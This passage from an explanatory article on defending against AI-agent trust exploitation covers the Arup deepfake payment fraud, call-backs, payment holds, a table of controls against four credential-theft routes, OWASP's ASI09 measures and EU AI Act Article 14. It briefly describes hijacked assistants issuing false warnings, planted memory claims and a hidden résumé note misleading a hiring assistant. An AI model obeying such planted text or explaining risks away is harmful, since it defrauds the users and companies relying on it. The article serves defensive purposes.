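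According to Hong Kong police, the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance, and the figures on the screen mainly gave orders. The employee discovered the fraud about a week after the first message, when checking with head office. Arup said nobody had broken into its systems. No AI assistant was involved, but like OWASP's finance operator, the employee had a convincing reason to approve a fraudulent payment.

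The simplest defence would have been a **call-back**, with the employee phoning the financial officer on a number from the company directory before the first transfer. The real officer would have known nothing about the transaction. Calling a number in the message or asking the people on the screen would have been useless. A call-back rule also has to cover every payment to a new account, however genuine it seems. The employee was right to be suspicious at first, but the video call removed that doubt, and a rule that required a call only in doubtful cases would then have stopped applying.

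Being told to keep a payment secret gives an employee a reason to skip the call, so the software could block the payment until somebody records that the call was made. An employee determined to obey could still make a false entry, but would be knowingly breaking a rule instead of making an honest mistake.

**Two-person approval** would have required a colleague to release each transfer. The colleague could have stopped the fraud by checking Arup's own records for a contract or invoice, since presumably neither existed. A colleague who relied on the first employee's account of the video call, or who had also been on it, would probably have approved the transfers.

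A **payment delay** holds the first transfer to a new account for a fixed time. A 24-hour hold might not have saved the money, because the fraud lasted about a week before the employee asked head office. A longer hold might have, and so might a daily limit on payments to new accounts, since the money went out in 15 transfers. A delay works best when someone uses the time to make a call-back.

**Help-desk identity checks** would not have helped Arup, because nobody asked it for a password or a new login. They matter where strong logins stop attackers from signing in directly. An attacker who can't get past an employee's passkey can phone the help desk, pretend to be the employee, claim to have lost their phone, and ask for a reset. Clorox, an American maker of household products, sued its IT contractor Cognizant in 2025, alleging that Cognizant's help desk had given a caller passwords in 2023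 without checking the caller's identity. Cognizant denies responsibility for the resulting attack.

The help desk should call the employee back on the number already on file or have their manager confirm the request in person. A video call isn't enough, because the fraudsters who targeted Arup used deepfakes to impersonate colleagues on one. An employee who really has lost their phone may have to wait until the manager is available, which is annoying but rare.

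### What each control stops

Nobody seems to have tested the same controls against all four routes of credential theft, so the entries below follow from how each control works.

| Control | False warning from a hijacked assistant | Malicious chatbot that asks for consent | Outside agent that applies for access | Counterfeit assistant that installs malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passkeys, with passwords turned off | Stops it | No effect | No effect | Protects the login, but not an open session |
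| Separate login window | Hides the secret from the agent, but not from a fake page | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Narrow, short-lived tokens | No effect on a stolen password | Limits the loss | Narrow permissions limit the loss | Limits the use of stolen tokens |
| Administrator approval of consent | No effect | Stops it for blocked permissions, unless the administrator is fooled | Stops an ordinary employee's mistake, but not an administrator's | No effect |
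| Agent identities and logs | Can reveal it afterwards | Can reveal it afterwards | Can reveal it, and allows a quick shutdown | No effect |
| Call-back before acting | Stops it if the user calls | Stops it if the user calls | Stops it if the administrator calls | Stops it if the user asks IT before installing |
| Two-person approval | No effect on the theft | No effect, unless consent needs two people | Stops it if the second person checks independently | No effect on the theft |
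| Payment delay | Limits later fraud | Limits later fraud | Limits later fraud | Limits later fraud |
| Help-desk identity checks | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Passkeys are the best protection against fake login pages, but they don't stop a deceived employee from granting a malicious app access to their account. Requiring an administrator to approve these consent grants removes much of that risk. Employers need both controls because administrator approval doesn't protect against fake login pages.

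Counterfeit assistants are the route criminals are known to use on a large scale, and most of these controls do little to stop them. A company can block them by letting work computers run only approved software, so a deceived employee can't install a fake. People at home have no IT department to do this for them. Official app stores help somewhat, but criminals occasionally get fakes past their checks.

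### What OWASP recommends

Zealynx's *OWASP ASI09 Explained* notes that human-agent trust exploitation is the only entry in OWASP's list whose stated target is the user's reasoning. Velida quotes nine recommended measures against it, four of which rely heavily on the user: confirmation before risky actions, a way to report suspicious behaviour, cues such as "low certainty" beside doubtful advice, and visual warnings on risky recommendations. HAT-Lab's results suggest that such measures help somewhat, but that users still miss most attacks.

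OWASP adds a condition to the reporting measure. The user should see a plain-language summary of the risk, and the model shouldn't write it, because a hijacked agent could use it to explain the danger away.

Two other measures can block an action outright. The first attaches a verifiable source and time to every recommendation and has software stop any action that lacks a trusted source. In the finance example, this could hold the payment if the claim about the supplier came only from the assistant's memory. It would fail if the attacker had planted the false claim in a trusted document, because a record of a claim's source doesn't show that the claim is true. The second measure prevents the agent from sending or changing anything while the user is looking at a preview, so that no harm occurs before the user decides.

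The remaining three measures are tamper-proof logs, monitoring for exposed data and risky actions, and alerts when an agent departs from its usual steps. These don't depend on the user, but someone has to respond to them. An alert that arrives an hour after a stranger gets a password is useful only if the company can still lock the account.

Velida's project shows how much work the list involves. Its agent's 12 tools can only read data, which makes many dangerous actions impossible. The project still had no button for reporting a suspicious reply, no automatic alerts and no tamper-proof log. Those gaps are reasonable in one person's side project, but harder to excuse in a company whose agents can make payments.

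### What European law will require

The European Commission's *Article 14*, part of the EU AI Act, names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people who oversee them to "remain aware" of this tendency, to disregard or reverse the output, and to stop the system.

These rules don't apply yet. The amending law of July 2026 extended the deadlines for high-risk systems, as the law firm Cooley explains. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products regulated under Annex I, such as medical devices. The hiring assistant misled by a hidden note in a résumé would probably fall under the rules from 2027, but an ordinary email assistant probably wouldn't.

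A provider could also perhaps satisfy Article 14's awareness requirement with a clear notice and some training material, but these would do little for a user who believes a false request to sign in. In Skitka's experiment, learning about automation bias did not reduce omission errors.

The article is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. Separate verification matters because a second person who only confirms the first one's conclusion adds little.

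### Costs and objections

Strong controls take time. Suppose a company adds 200 new suppliers a year and each call-back takes an employee 15 minutes, at $40 an hour. The calls would take 50 hours and cost $2,000 a year, so they would pay for themselves if they prevented one $20,000 fraud every ten years. The cost of holding payments is harder to estimate. A supplier who needs the money today may refuse to ship, and the company will want an exception for urgent cases. Criminals routinely claim urgency, so an exception that a senior manager can grant by message gives them a reason to impersonate that manager.

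People also work around controls that get in their way. An employee who waits two weeks for an administrator to approve a useful assistant may forward her work email to a private account and use the assistant there, where the company's consent policy and logs can't protect it. Answering requests quickly and keeping a good list of approved assistants are therefore part of the control.

A more basic objection is that these limits remove much of what makes an agent worth having. OpenAI sells Dots partly on their ability to sign in and buy things while the user does something else. An agent that needs a fingerprint for every login can't work overnight, and one with an hour's read-only access to a calendar can't rebook a cancelled flight. The loss is real but varies greatly between tasks. Most of an assistant's work doesn't require it to change a password, approve another application or pay somebody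 new. A company could block only those actions and otherwise leave the agent fairly free.

Two-person approval has a weakness that more staff can't fix. If each approver would wrongly accept a false payment with probability *q*, and their mistakes have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that both accept it is

*q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*)

Suppose each approver accepts 40% of false payments (*q* = 40%). If their errors are independent (*ρ* = 0), 16% of false payments get past both. This rises to 28% if the correlation between their errors is 0.5. If they always make the same mistakes (*ρ* = 1), it is 40%, and the second approver stops no false payments that the first one missed.

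Two approvers' errors are probably highly correlated when both rely on the same source, as Skitka's pairs did with their shared aid. A company can lower the correlation by giving them different evidence. One might read the assistant's report while the other sees only the supplier's original contract and the bank details already on file. The approver without the report will be slower and will sometimes hold up a payment that the assistant had checked correctly.
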